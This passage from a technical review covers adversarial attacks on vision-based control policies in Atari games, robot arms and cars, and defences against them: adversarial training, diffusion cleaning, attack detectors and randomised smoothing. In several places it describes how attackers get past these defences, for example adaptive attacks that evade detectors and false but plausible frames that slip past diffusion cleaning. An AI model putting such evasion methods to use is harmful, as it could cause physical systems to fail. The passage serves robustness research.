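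Direct tests on a fleet would be better evidence. In the tests on commercial cars, one attack pattern hid a stop sign from the same car in all three runs. But the researchers tested only one car of each model, so they did not show that other cars share the error.

In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared the internal visual features of two vision-language-action models on the same images. A linear formula could predict about 65 percent of the variation in one model's features from the other's. This suggests that a patch that shifts one model's features will tend to shift the other's. They used this similarity to design a single patch on one model, and report that it worked on other models and in physical tests.

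However, attacks do not reliably transfer between models. The arm-like patch tested by Fu and colleagues made some models fail nearly every attempt but had little effect on others. Swearingen likewise says that a pattern that beats one model often fails against several different ones. Shared weakness is therefore a greater concern for vehicles running identical software than for vehicles from different companies.

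Cars running the same policy can all fail in the same way even without an attacker. If the policy misreads a certain kind of roadworks sign, for example, every car may make the same mistake. But an attacker can put the trigger in many places at once, or wait until failures would do the most harm.

### A research puzzle or a real threat?

Some of the disagreement comes from confusing whether small perturbations are worth studying with whether attackers would use them. They can be an interesting puzzle about how networks learn even if no sensible attacker would use them. In the 2021 talk *Adversarial attacks that matter*, Carlini asked "Do we have real attacks yet?" and judged examples by whether they had new ideas, a real system and a realistic threat model. Ad blocking met all three. Its threat model is realistic because websites have an obvious motive to get advertisements past a blocker,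 and they control what appears on their pages.

A forum post, *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?*, agrees with Gilmer and colleagues and speculates that the research became so popular for two reasons that have little to do with security. A researcher can define the problem in one short equation and work on it without knowing much about any particular application, and the results are funny because a tiny change causes an absurd mistake.

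The history partly supports this view. According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow and his 2014 coauthors intended perturbations with a fixed norm limit as an easy-to-evaluate toy problem. They hoped that solutions would carry over to more realistic problems, but by 2018 the best solutions did not seem to. Goodfellow still considered the research useful when it revealed something basic about neural networks, since this might later matter for security.

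Carlini takes a similar position in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. He says that a cat picture altered so that a classifier labels it "guacamole" is not a real threat, but that it points to a fundamental weakness in machine learning models, which can easily be made to perform very badly in settings that matter. If he is right, a small perturbation can be worth studying even if no attacker would use it, provided that the same weakness also causes failures in ordinary use.

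## Does sensitivity to chosen perturbations predict failures when nobody is attacking?

Sensitivity to chosen perturbations predicts failures under random noise fairly well, at least in image classifiers, but it is a poor predictor of what happens when a camera or an object moves. The evidence therefore only partly supports the safety argument for studying small perturbations, which is that a policy that fails when someone changes its camera image very slightly may also fail under ordinary blur, glare or a shifted camera.

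*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) defines corruption robustness as average performance over common disturbances, and adversarial robustness as performance under the worst small change. A policy could perform very well on average but very badly in the worst case, so using adversarial robustness to predict failures without an attacker requires evidence that the two are usually correlated.

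### What errors under noise imply

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, linked sensitivity to chosen perturbations with errors under Gaussian noise, which adds an independent random amount, typically of size σ, to every pixel value. For a linear model the link is exact. If 1 percent of the noisy versions of an image cause an error, the nearest error lies 2.33σ from the clean image in Euclidean distance, because 1 percent of the area under a bell curve lies more than 2.33 standard deviations above the mean.

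A linear model's errors all lie beyond a flat boundary. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to that boundary matters, and its typical size is σ however many pixels there are. For an Atari policy with 28,224 input values, the noise as a whole has a typical length of √28,224 × σ, or 168σ. If the boundary is 2.33σ away, an attacker who moves straight towards it needs a change about 72 times shorter than the noise.

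For example, the linear Pong policy from earlier has weights of 0.01 and −0.01 and a preference of 0.2 for "up". The nearest image it gets wrong is 0.12 from the clean image. The table shows how often noise alone would make it choose "down".

| Noise per pixel (σ) | In brightness steps out of 255 | Typical length of the noise | Frames with the wrong action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 | 3.4 | 1 in 750 million |
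| 0.03 | 8 | 5.0 | 1 in 28,000 |
| 0.05 | 13 | 8.4 | 1 in 120 |
| 0.10 | 26 | 16.8 | 1 in 9 |

At 30 decisions a second, one error in 28,000 frames means a wrong action about every 15 minutes, while one in 750 million means a wrong action about every nine months. The attack is equally easy in every row of the table, so even in a linear model, a nearby error predicts ordinary failures only if the camera is noisy enough.

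The image classifiers that Ford and colleagues tested behaved much as the formula predicts, even though neural networks are not linear. For most images, the nearest error the researchers could find was about as far away as it would have been in a linear model with the same error rate under noise. In one example, 0.1 percent of the noisy versions of a panda photograph were classified as "miniature poodle". The formula predicted a distance of 0.246 to the nearest such error, and a search found one at 0.189. The fit was not perfect, since the researchers also found a different wrong label at only 0.024.

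A theorem covers any model whose input images are perturbed by Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. If the noise causes errors 1 percent of the time, at least half of the noisy images lie within 2.33σ of an image the model gets wrong. The theorem doesn't guarantee an error that close to the clean image.

Both results start from errors under noise and infer that chosen perturbations exist. The safety argument depends on the reverse inference, from chosen perturbations to errors under noise. That inference can fail because the inputs that cause an error may occupy a region so small that noise almost never lands in it. Resistance to chosen perturbations doesn't guarantee resistance to noise either. Ford and colleagues examined a handwritten-digit classifier that training had made more robust to small chosen perturbations but no more robust to noise.

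### Why noise can't stand in for fog or a moved camera

Random noise changes an image a little in every direction at once, so part of the change always points towards the nearest error. Fog, glare and rotation each change an image in a particular way, which may or may not lead to an error.

Suppose sunlight brightens every pixel of the linear Pong policy's input by 0.05. If half of the weights are positive and half are negative, the effects cancel and the margin in favor of "up" stays at 0.2. If 51 percent are negative, the margin falls by 0.28 and the policy chooses "down". The nearest input that causes an error is 0.12 away in both cases, so an engineer can't use that distance to predict whether sunlight will cause a failure.

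In classifiers, too, robustness to adversarial perturbations does not guarantee robustness to ordinary image changes. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training, which trains a network on perturbed images, improved accuracy under noise and blur but reduced it under the most severe change in contrast. There, the adversarially trained network was 55 percent accurate, compared with 86 percent for an ordinary one.

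Later studies disagreed about the overall effect of adversarial training on robustness to common corruptions. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports that standard adversarial training can strongly reduce it, especially for fog and contrast. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) found that adversarial training can help. According to *Joint rotational invariance and adversarial training of a dual-stream Transformer* (2022), the size of the perturbations used in training may explain part of the disagreement. The adversarially trained network in that study was not especially robust to common corruptions, which surprised the researchers.

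These results also may not carry over from classifiers to policies. *RobustNav* (2021), which presents a set of navigation tests for simulated robots, reports that visual corruptions affect navigation differently from object recognition.

### Small natural changes in Atari games

*Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) compared the two kinds of failure in the same game-playing policies, all from the DQN family. One perturbation was an attack that used the policy's parameters to search for the smallest change that would alter its preferred action. The other six used no information about the policy. The table shows the average loss of score over ten runs, where 0 means a normal score and 1 means the lowest possible score.

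| Change to every frame | Bank Heist | James Bond | Pong | River Raid | Time Pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised attack | 0.98 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.57 |
| Brightness and contrast | 0.97 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.66 |
| Blur | 0.98 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| Rotation | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| Shift | 0.99 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| Compression artefacts | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
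| Change of perspective | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.62 |

The natural changes did about as much damage as the attack, and often more. Most were small. The rotations were between 1.4 and 5 degrees and the shifts were at most two pixels in each direction, changes that a loose camera mount could easily produce.

In some ways, the comparison makes the natural changes look more harmful relative to the attack than they are. The attack was designed to change the policy's action, which does not always do the most harm, and the estimate of the 0.45 loss it caused in James Bond was very uncertain. Korkmaz used different settings for each game, so the table shows that damaging small changes exist, but not how much damage a typical one does. Some of the brightness settings were also far from ordinary. In River Raid, the setting would turn every pixel darker than about 115 out of 255 black.

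Korkmaz then tested policies from two adversarial training methods on Bank Heist and Pong. At the settings in the table, most policies lost nearly all their performance however they had been trained, so the test could hardly distinguish the training methods. In one exception, blur barely reduced an adversarially trained policy's performance in Bank Heist but reduced the ordinary policy's by 98 percent.

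Korkmaz varied the size of the changes and found that adding between 3 and 20 brightness steps to every pixel made an adversarially trained policy collapse but hardly affected an ordinary one. A finding from an earlier paper, *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (Korkmaz, 2021), may explain this. The smallest perturbations that fool adversarially trained policies consist more of broad, gradual changes across the image than those that fool ordinary policies, and a uniform change in brightness is the broadest change of this kind.

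In the 2023 results, policies that were fragile under attack were also fragile under small natural changes, but making them less fragile under attack did not reliably help with the natural changes.

### Robot policies under ordinary changes

Vision-language-action models are trained on far more varied images than Atari policies, but the 2025 models were often just as fragile. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten of them on the simulated LIBERO tasks, changing one aspect of the scene at a time. The table shows success rates for five of the ten.

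| Model | No change | Camera moved | Lighting | Background | Sensor noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 77% | 1% | 4% | 25% | 19% |
| UniVLA | 95% | 4% | 59% | 80% | 25% |
| π0 | 94% | 16% | 80% | 79% | 79% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one camera | 95% | 17% | 68% | 93% | 51% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, with wrist camera | 97% | 60% | 86% | 92% | 77% |

These models' robustness varies with the type of change, so no single number describes it. Moving the camera almost disabled π0, but changing the lighting, changing the background or adding noise each lowered its score by only about 15 points. UniVLA performed well with new backgrounds but badly with noise. Some camera changes were slight turns of 2 to 10 degrees, while others doubled the camera's distance or moved it far around the scene.

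The table includes OpenVLA-OFT with and without a camera on the robot's wrist. Adding this second viewpoint, which stays close-up when the main camera moves, helped a great deal.

Newer models do much better. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports a model that succeeded in 97 percent of standard LIBERO attempts and, without further training, 80 percent of the LIBERO-Plus variants. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 88 percent on LIBERO-Plus, though its model still had trouble when the viewpoint changed or objects were greatly rearranged. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), training on the same scenes rendered from several viewpoints raised success with a moved camera from 17 to 87 percent. A lack of varied training views therefore probably caused much of the 2025 models' trouble with cameras.

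Some ordinary failures have nothing to do with excessive sensitivity. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) moved the objects in LIBERO tasks, and success rates fell from above 90 percent to nearly zero. The robot arm often reached for where the object had been during training. When the researchers removed the object, the arm still closed its gripper on empty air.

These policies failed because they responded too little to the image. A policy that ignored its camera would resist every adversarial perturbation, since nothing in the image could change its actions, but it would fail whenever a moved object required a different action. Tests of sensitivity to small perturbations could not reveal this fault, because they only check that the action stays the same when the scene does.

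### Random and worst-case conditions in the same models

In *Eva-VLA*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison of random and searched perturbations. They varied three things in LIBERO: the orientation of objects, the position and strength of a light, and the position of an everyday picture, such as a barcode, on the table. They first chose the settings at random, then used a search program that tried 10 settings at a time for 50 rounds, each time moving towards those that disturbed the robot most. The search needed no access to the models' parameters.

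The table shows average failure rates, with random settings before the arrow and the worst settings found after it.

| Model | No change | Object orientation | Lighting | Picture on the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 24% | 56% → 83% | 38% → 63% | 33% → 71% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 5% | 42% → 68% | 26% → 48% | 21% → 56% |
| UniVLA | 7% | 50% → 88% | 13% → 35% | 14% → 64% |
| π0.5 | 4% | 35% → 86% | 5% → 12% | 12% → 46% |

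The models rank in the same order under random and worst-case lighting, so one result would have predicted the other. The two rankings are also nearly the same for changes to the picture on the table. They differ for object orientation, where π0.5 did best under random rotations but had a worst-case failure rate 18 percentage points higher than OpenVLA-OFT's. Results for one kind of change also did not reliably predict results for another, since the worst lighting hardly affected π0.5, but it failed most of the time under the worst orientations. With only four models, these rankings are suggestive at best.

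These searches varied physical settings rather than pixel values, which should make the failures they found more like those that happen without an attacker. The link is probably weaker for optimised patterns. The policy that Wu and colleagues tested usually couldn't recover from two seconds of an adversarial patch but almost always recovered from a random one. Its weakness against the adversarial patch was therefore almost no help in predicting how it would cope with an ordinary object in the same part of the picture.

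Some policies fail often even when the perturbation is chosen at random. In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) tested SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, under a simulated spotlight. On one group of tasks, success fell from 81 percent to 15 percent with random spotlight settings and to zero with optimised ones. They argue that such models fail because they generalise poorly, and that even simple attacks can exploit this.

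The same study shows how a good worst-case result can mislead. A version of SmolVLA trained on images with randomly altered colours kept its normal success rate under the worst spotlight. But on a real arm in ordinary light, policies trained this way succeeded at most 49 percent of the time when they had to choose between a red ball and a blue one, compared with 79 percent for an ordinary SmolVLA. The training had apparently taught the policies to ignore colour, which made them resistant to coloured light but poor at telling the balls apart.

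Training a robot policy against worst-case errors in its actions can also make it more robust to some image changes and less robust to others. In *RobustVLA*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a version of π0 to tolerate the most harmful small errors in its actions. Its success rate rose from 21 to 41 percent with dead pixels in the camera, but fell from 75 to 63 percent with a shifted image and from 73 to 64 percent with a rotated one. A fuller version of the method, which also trained on altered images, improved all three rates.

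### Would the worst case ever happen by chance?

The strongest objection to the safety argument is that worst-case images may never occur without an attacker. In the linear Pong example, random changes of 0.001 per pixel would reverse the policy's choice only if they shifted its preference 119 times as far as they typically do, which would not happen by accident in any realistic amount of play.

Liu and colleagues found something similar when they searched for physical settings that make π0.5 fail. In one group of tasks, the object rotations they found raised its failure rate to 98 percent. When they spread the rotations over a range ten times as wide, the failure rate dropped to 18 percent, the same as for random rotations. The failures were concentrated in a small region that random rotations rarely hit.

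But a small region can matter for a machine that operates constantly. If a robot always fails in one arrangement that comes up once in 10,000 tasks, a random test of 500 tasks has about a 5 percent chance of including it. A fleet that carries out a million tasks would encounter it about 100 times. A search guided by signs of failure might find it within 500 trials, the number of settings Liu and colleagues' program tried.

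Randomly drawn test conditions can also differ from those that arise in ordinary use. Liu and colleagues drew orientations uniformly from all possible rotations, which makes a cup lying exactly on its side rare. In a real kitchen, cups get knocked over and end up on their sides. A worst case in a uniformly drawn test may be quite common in use, or it may hardly ever occur, like a spotlight of a very particular colour. Searching for worst cases doesn't measure how often each condition arises in use, so someone has to estimate that.

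Some evidence suggests that searches find real faults and not just freak combinations. When Liu and colleagues retrained π0.5 on the cases their search had found, its worst-case failure rate fell from 86 to 57 percent for object orientation and from 46 to 24 percent for the picture on the table. Its failure rate in unchanged scenes rose only from 4 to 5 percent. These figures don't show whether failures under random conditions also fell, which would matter more for safety. *RedVLA* (2026), which searches for physical arrangements that cause unsafe behaviour, reports that its attacks still succeeded 86 percent of the time on average when the researchers also corrupted the camera images, so the failures probably didn't depend on an exact combination of pixels.

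Searching for failures is therefore most useful for safety when it covers conditions that could arise without an attacker, such as camera angles, lighting and object positions. A search over individual pixel values may reveal a flaw in what the policy learned, but it gives an engineer little idea of which ordinary scenes are likely to cause failures.

### How well does one kind of robustness predict the other?

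Results from separate studies allow a rough check of whether three models' sensitivity to attack predicts their other failures. Xu and colleagues' adversarial patch did the most damage to OpenVLA, less to OpenVLA-OFT and the least to π0. In LIBERO-Plus, OpenVLA was again the weakest, by a wide margin. But OpenVLA-OFT succeeded almost four times as often as π0 when the camera moved, and about as often under sensor noise.

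Very fragile policies seem to fail both kinds of test, perhaps because a policy that generalises badly fails under almost any change. Among better policies, attack results don't reliably predict which will cope with a moved camera or a change of light. A failure under a chosen perturbation is a good reason to test the policy in related ordinary conditions, but it doesn't show how often the policy will fail in them.

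## Can a policy be made robust, and at what cost?

Training can make a policy much more resistant to small changes in pixel values, and when those changes are limited to a very small size, a proof can sometimes rule out every attack. Protection against printed patches is weaker, and none of the defences covered here reliably stops false but realistic frames. Most defences also reduce ordinary performance, slow the system down or cause false alarms.

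A test of a defence means little unless the attacker knows about the defence. Suppose a robot blurs every image before using it. An attacker who doesn't know this may compute a pattern that the blur destroys, but an informed attacker can include the blur in the calculation and find a pattern that survives it. Researchers call an attack designed around a particular defence an *adaptive attack*. Real attackers may learn about a defence from papers, published code or repeated trials, so a test without an adaptive attack probably overstates the protection.

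### Penalising changes in the action

The limit on lost reward that Zhang, Chen and colleagues proved in 2020 depends on how far a perturbation can shift the policy's action probabilities. They therefore added a penalty for such shifts to the training loss. For a DQN, the method works as follows:

1. Take a training frame and note the preferred action, a*.
2. Among all images within the budget, find the one where another action does best compared with a*.
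3. Penalise the policy unless a* still leads by a small margin on that image.

A gradient search can carry out step 2, but it may miss the worst image. *Convex relaxation* instead encloses each bend in the network's response between straight lines to give an upper limit on how well any other action could do. If a* beats that limit, no perturbation within the budget can change the action. For the linear Pong policy described earlier, the calculation is exact. The largest possible shift is 282 × ε, so no budget below 0.0007 can overturn a preference of 0.2.

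The table shows Atari scores without an attack and under a ten-step gradient attack with a budget of 1/255, or one brightness step.

| Training | Pong | Freeway | Bank Heist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21 → −21 | 34 → 0 | 1,308 → 56 |
| Half of the training frames attacked | 10 → −21 | 25 → 0 | 1,126 → 9 |
| Penalty, gradient search | 21 → 21 | 34 → 24 | 1,245 → 1,006 |
| Penalty, convex relaxation | 21 → 21 | 30 → 30 | 1,235 → 1,232 |

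Simply training on attacked frames lowered ordinary scores and gave no protection. The penalty with convex relaxation worked very well at this budget, but it lowered the ordinary score by 12 percent in Freeway and 6 percent in Bank Heist. Zhang, Chen and colleagues computed the attacks on the defended policies themselves, and attacks with 50 gradient steps did no more damage than attacks with ten.

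Convex relaxation can also be used to prove that no attack within the budget would change a given action. In the games played, the proof covered every action in Pong and Freeway, 98 percent in Bank Heist, and 48 percent in Road Runner. The attacks tried did not lower the Road Runner score, but a better attack might change some of the actions the proof did not cover. Those actions may also be safe, since convex relaxation often overestimates what an attacker can do.

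These results apply only to changes of up to one brightness step. Korkmaz found that adversarially trained policies can be more fragile than ordinary ones under some natural changes.

### Training against an attacker that learns

The penalty limits how much the action changes, but a policy may also need a different strategy when its observations are unreliable. In 2021, Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained policies against the learned attacker that had made simulated robots walk backwards. Throughout training, they alternated between improving the policy and improving the attacker, holding the other fixed each time.

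The table compares scores without an attack with the lowest scores under six types of attack, including hundreds of separately trained attackers. For each method, the team trained 21 policies and reported the one with median robustness.

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3,167 → 636 | 4,472 → 1,086 | 5,687 → −872 | 7,117 → −660 |
| Penalty only | 3,705 → 1,076 | 4,487 → 2,908 | 4,292 → 2,511 | 3,632 → 3,028 |
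| Learned attacker only | 2,559 → 976 | 3,138 → 2,213 | 4,894 → 33 | 5,417 → 2,170 |
| Learned attacker, penalty and memory | 3,291 → 1,772 | 3,842 → 3,239 | 5,359 → 3,765 | 6,157 → 4,806 |

The combination did best under attack on all four robots. It lowered the ordinary score by 6 to 14 percent on three of them and raised it slightly on the fourth. The penalty alone halved HalfCheetah's ordinary score.

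The experiment also shows why a defence needs retesting as attacks improve. The Ant policy trained with the penalty scored 3,412 under the strongest earlier attack, but only 2,511 under the learned attacker. A stronger attacker might also lower the scores in the bottom row, because this kind of training comes with no proof of robustness.

These policies did not use camera images. According to Sun and colleagues, training methods of this kind are resource-intensive and do not scale to images.

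### Cleaning the image with a diffusion model

One defence uses a diffusion model trained on normal frames to estimate the true frame, which the policy then acts on. The model treats the perturbed frame as a noisy one and often uses earlier frames as a guide. It tends to remove faint adversarial noise because that noise doesn't look like anything in the training data.

Sun and colleagues report that two such defences, DMBP and DP-DQN, withstand strong attacks bounded by a pixel norm, even when the bound is large. Their attack, SHIFT, got past these defences because its frames already look normal. If an attacker erases a pedestrian and the frame still looks plausible, a model that restores plausibility has nothing to correct. The test was demanding because the attacker knew the policy and every defence in use.

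Diffusion cleaning does not guarantee that the reconstructed frame is correct. A model trained mostly on empty roads might remove a real but rare object. Cleaning also adds delay, because the model usually has to run several times for each frame before the policy can act.

### Detecting an attack

A control policy has information that an image classifier lacks, because it knows what it observed a moment ago and what it did next. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, used this to check each new frame in five Atari games:

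1. A separate network predicts the current frame from earlier frames and actions.
2. The policy computes its action probabilities twice, once from the frame it received and once from the predicted frame.
3. If the two sets of probabilities differ by more than a threshold, the system reports an attack and acts on the predicted frame instead.

The method detected attacks better than three detectors designed for single images, and the agents kept much of their score even when the attacker altered a large share of the frames. But the attacker didn't know about the detector. Lin, Liu and colleagues suggest two ways an informed attacker could evade it: start the attack several frames earlier, so that the prediction is wrong too, or design a perturbation that makes the predicted frame misleading. They describe defence against such an attacker as an open problem. The version of SHIFT that builds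 a consistent false history might also evade the detector, because the predictor would be working from that history.

The detector's accuracy depends on how well it predicts the next frame. Lin, Liu and colleagues trained the predictor on a million frames from each game, and they expect the method to be hard to extend to uncontrolled surroundings, where the next frame is much less certain.

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions*, tested their detector against attackers who knew about it. The detector measures how sharply the policy's loss curves around a frame by taking a small step along the gradient and comparing the actual loss with the loss a straight line would predict. On normal frames, the actual loss is usually lower than the prediction by a fairly steady amount. The gap is smaller on attacked frames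 because the attacker has already searched nearby for a point where further small changes bring little benefit. The check needs only one gradient calculation and two runs of the policy.

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen set the threshold so that 1 percent of normal frames caused a false alarm. Across seven games, the detector caught an average of 86 percent of frames altered by a strong standard attack that was not designed to evade it. When the attacker also tried to make the curvature look normal, the detector caught 63 percent. They considered only attacks that kept at least 90 percent of their effect on the policy, so an attacker willing to do less damage might evade the detector more often.

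A rival detector did far worse. It caught 26 to 91 percent of frames altered with the fast gradient sign method, depending on the game, but an adaptive attack reduced this to 0.6 to 1.6 percent. That is about the same as its false-alarm rate, so it could barely distinguish altered frames from clean ones.

Even a 1 percent false-alarm rate is high for a vehicle, because at 30 frames a second it means an alarm about every three seconds. If the system reacted only when at least four out of ten frames caused an alarm, and frames were independent, false alarms would fall to about one every two days of driving. The system would still catch 96 percent of ten-frame attacks at the 63 percent detection rate. Actual performance would be worse because frames are not independent, and whatever causes a false alarm in one frame will probably still be there in the next.

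### Defending vision-language-action models against patches

Xu and colleagues tried to make OpenVLA ignore the patches they had designed to disrupt its image encoder. They retrained only the encoder, so the rest of the model needed no changes. If E₀ is the original encoder, E the new one, o a normal image and o′ the same image with a patch, training minimises

½‖E(o) − E₀(o)‖² + ½‖E(o′) − E₀(o)‖²

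The first term keeps the encoder's output for normal images unchanged. The second makes its output for a patched image match the original output for the same image without the patch. The patch kept changing during training, and the team reset it to random values every 1,000 steps so that the encoder wouldn't learn to resist just one pattern.

The table shows average success on LIBERO.

| Patch in the image | Original encoder | Retrained encoder |
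|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 73% |
| Random | 53% | 73% |
| Xu and colleagues' patch | 0% | 34% |
| Earlier attack on the arm's position | 3% | 39% |
| Earlier attack on all action values | 3% | 22% |

The retrained encoder made random patches almost harmless and lowered the ordinary success rate by only about 1.5 percentage points, but adversarial patches still caused most attempts to fail. Results also varied by task. With Xu and colleagues' patch in view, the robot completed 61 percent of the spatial tasks but only 9 percent of the long ones, where there is more time for something to go wrong.

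Xu and colleagues do not say whether they computed new patches against the retrained encoder. If they reused patches designed for the original one, the success rates under attack probably overstate the retrained encoder's robustness. Training on patched images may also harm the policy, because a patch can cover an object the robot needs. The encoder would then learn to produce the same output whether or not that object is visible.

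*Detect and Suppress* (2026) defends a policy by changing the model's internal representations while the robot is running, without altering the image or the model's parameters. It also notes that JPEG compression and blurring give little protection against patches computed from the opening frames of a run. *RECLAIM* (2026) bases its defense on feedback from the model's attention, the weight the model gives to different parts of the image.

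*CertVLA* (2026) aims for a certified defence, meaning one with a proof, against physical attacks on these models. Certified defences for image classifiers often make several copies of the picture, cover a different region in each, and classify every copy. If the cover is larger than the adversarial patch, at least one copy hides the patch completely. A suitable rule for combining the answers can then guarantee the correct label, provided the classifier can still recognise the picture with parts of it hidden. That condition may be hard to meet for a robot, since covering the gripper or a small object could remove information it needs.

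### Randomised smoothing

*Randomised smoothing* gives a guarantee without analysing the network's internals. The system adds random noise to many copies of the image, runs the policy on each copy and takes the most common action. Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that this action cannot change within a certain distance of the original image, as *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains.

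This distance, the *certified radius*, follows from a worst-case argument. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ for every pixel value, and the policy chooses action A on a fraction p of noisy copies. Of all such policies, the easiest to attack has a flat boundary, with A on one side and a single rival action on the other. As in the earlier calculation for linear models, the original image must lie σΦ⁻¹(p) from that boundary. A fraction p of the bell curve lies below the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above its mean.

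If an attacker moves the image a distance r straight towards the boundary, A's share of the vote falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

A keeps its majority until r reaches σΦ⁻¹(p). With more than two actions, the radius depends on the probability of the leading action, p_A, and of the runner-up, p_B:

R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

With σ = 0.1 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the two inverse values are 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.05 × 2.56 = 0.128. R limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation over the whole image. If the perturbation is spread evenly over the 28,224 inputs of an Atari policy, each pixel value can change by 0.128/168, or about 0.0008. That is a fifth of an 8-bit brightness step, so rounding would remove the perturbation.

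Guaranteeing that the action stays the same when every pixel changes by a full brightness step would require a radius of 0.66. With σ = 0.1, the policy would have to choose the same action on all but about one in 45 billion noisy copies. With σ = 0.5, it would only have to do so on 91 percent of copies, but noise that strong would hide much of the picture.

Patches are even further outside the radius in the example. A patch of 50 by 50 colour pixels, the size Xu and colleagues used, has a Euclidean length of 26 if it changes each value by 0.3, which is about 200 times that radius.

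The system must also estimate the probabilities from a limited number of copies. *SafeMed-R1* (2025), which applies smoothing to a model that answers questions about medical images, uses a lower limit that is very likely to be below the true probability. If all of 100 copies lead to the same action, the system can be 99.9 percent confident only that p is at least 0.933. With σ = 0.1 and two actions, the radius is then 0.15. If all of 10,000 copies agree, the radius rises to 0.32, so a hundred times as much computation roughly doubles it. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that using 100 to 1,000 times fewer copies than usual often loses little.

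The guarantee applies only to the smoothed policy, which takes the vote. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) reports that smoothing with σ = 0.1 lowered the success rate without an attack to about 65 percent for every method tested. The researchers therefore chose to deploy the policy without smoothing, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

### Why voting doesn't suit every robot

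Smoothing suits policies that choose from a short list of actions, such as the buttons in a game. Seferis and colleagues show that it can also work for a vision-language model if its answer counts as one of a fixed set of commands. But a robot arm's movements are usually continuous, so two noisy copies of the input will almost never produce the same numbers, and a majority vote can't select an action.

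Patil and colleagues therefore averaged the actions from 100 noisy copies. This can go wrong when there is more than one good way to do a task. If a robot can push an object from the left or the right, for example, the average of the two movements may send the arm straight into it.

The method was tested on five behaviour-cloning policies, with an attack that could change each pixel value by up to 16 steps out of 256. The table shows success rates for the cube-lifting task and scores for the block-pushing task. In each pair, the first number is without smoothing and the second is with it.

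| Policy | Lifting, no attack | Lifting, attack | Pushing, no attack | Pushing, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic behaviour cloning | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.48, 0.52 | 0.74, 0.74 | 0.08, 0.08 |
| LSTM-GMM | 1.00, 0.93 | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.66, 0.54 | 0.00, 0.00 |
| Implicit behaviour cloning | 0.95, 0.80 | 0.21, 0.50 | 0.68, 0.67 | 0.38, 0.50 |
| Diffusion Policy | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.25, 0.98 | 0.88, 0.84 | 0.23, 0.24 |
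| VQ-BET | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.08, 0.66 | 0.72, 0.71 | 0.10, 0.10 |

Smoothing almost completely protected Diffusion Policy on the lifting task but hardly helped it on the pushing task. Patil and colleagues suggest this is because there are several good ways to push the block. That is plausible, but they also used half as much noise on the pushing task (σ = 0.05 instead of 0.1), which could explain part of the difference.

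The good results on the lifting task do not come with a guarantee. On an image with 28,224 values, the attack could have a Euclidean length of 10.5, about 80 times the radius in the earlier example. Patil and colleagues also don't describe adapting the attack to the averaging, so an attacker who knows about it might do better.

Smoothing can also slow a policy down. The Diffusion Policy refines each set of eight actions in 100 steps, so smoothing with 100 copies takes 10,000 runs of the refining network. A powerful processor can do many of these at once, but a small robot may not have one.

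### Proving that the whole system is safe

Proving individual actions safe may not guarantee the outcome of a task. If every action in a game is proved safe, the attacker can't change any of them, so the game produces the same frames as it would without an attack and the score is guaranteed for that game. But if the attacker can change even one action, the game may reach frames that the proof doesn't cover. Zhang, Chen and colleagues conclude that a guaranteed reward is impossible for most reinforcement learning tasks because the environments are too complex.

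Formal verification of the closed loop tries to avoid this problem by proving that a property holds in every situation the system could reach. The earlier lane-keeping example, in which the policy removes a tenth of the car's apparent distance from the lane centre at each frame, illustrates this.

Suppose a proof shows that the network's estimate of the car's position is never wrong by more than 0.5 m. If the car is within 0.5 m of the centre, its next distance is at most 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5 m. The same argument applies at every later step, so the car stays within 0.5 m of the centre whatever the attacker does within the limit. This holds however many wrong steering decisions the policy makes.

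The 0.5 m limit is difficult to prove for a real camera because the proof needs a mathematical description of every image the car might receive from each position, including different roads, shadows, rain and traffic. A simplified camera model makes the calculation possible, but the proof then covers only the images that model can produce. The overestimates from convex relaxation can also grow from layer to layer and from one time step to the next until the proof can no longer rule out a crash.

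Verification is most practical for small networks, simple surroundings and narrow claims, such as that a car will stay in a marked lane at a fixed speed. Verification can't show that the car will always recognise a pedestrian, because nobody has a complete mathematical description of what pedestrians look like.

### Extra sensors, tracking and a safe fallback

Other protections leave the policy as it is and limit the harm that a wrong output can do. Using several cameras makes it harder for one pattern to control everything the policy receives. For example, the textured ball that Yang and colleagues put in a robot's workspace did about half as much damage when it appeared in only one of three camera views.

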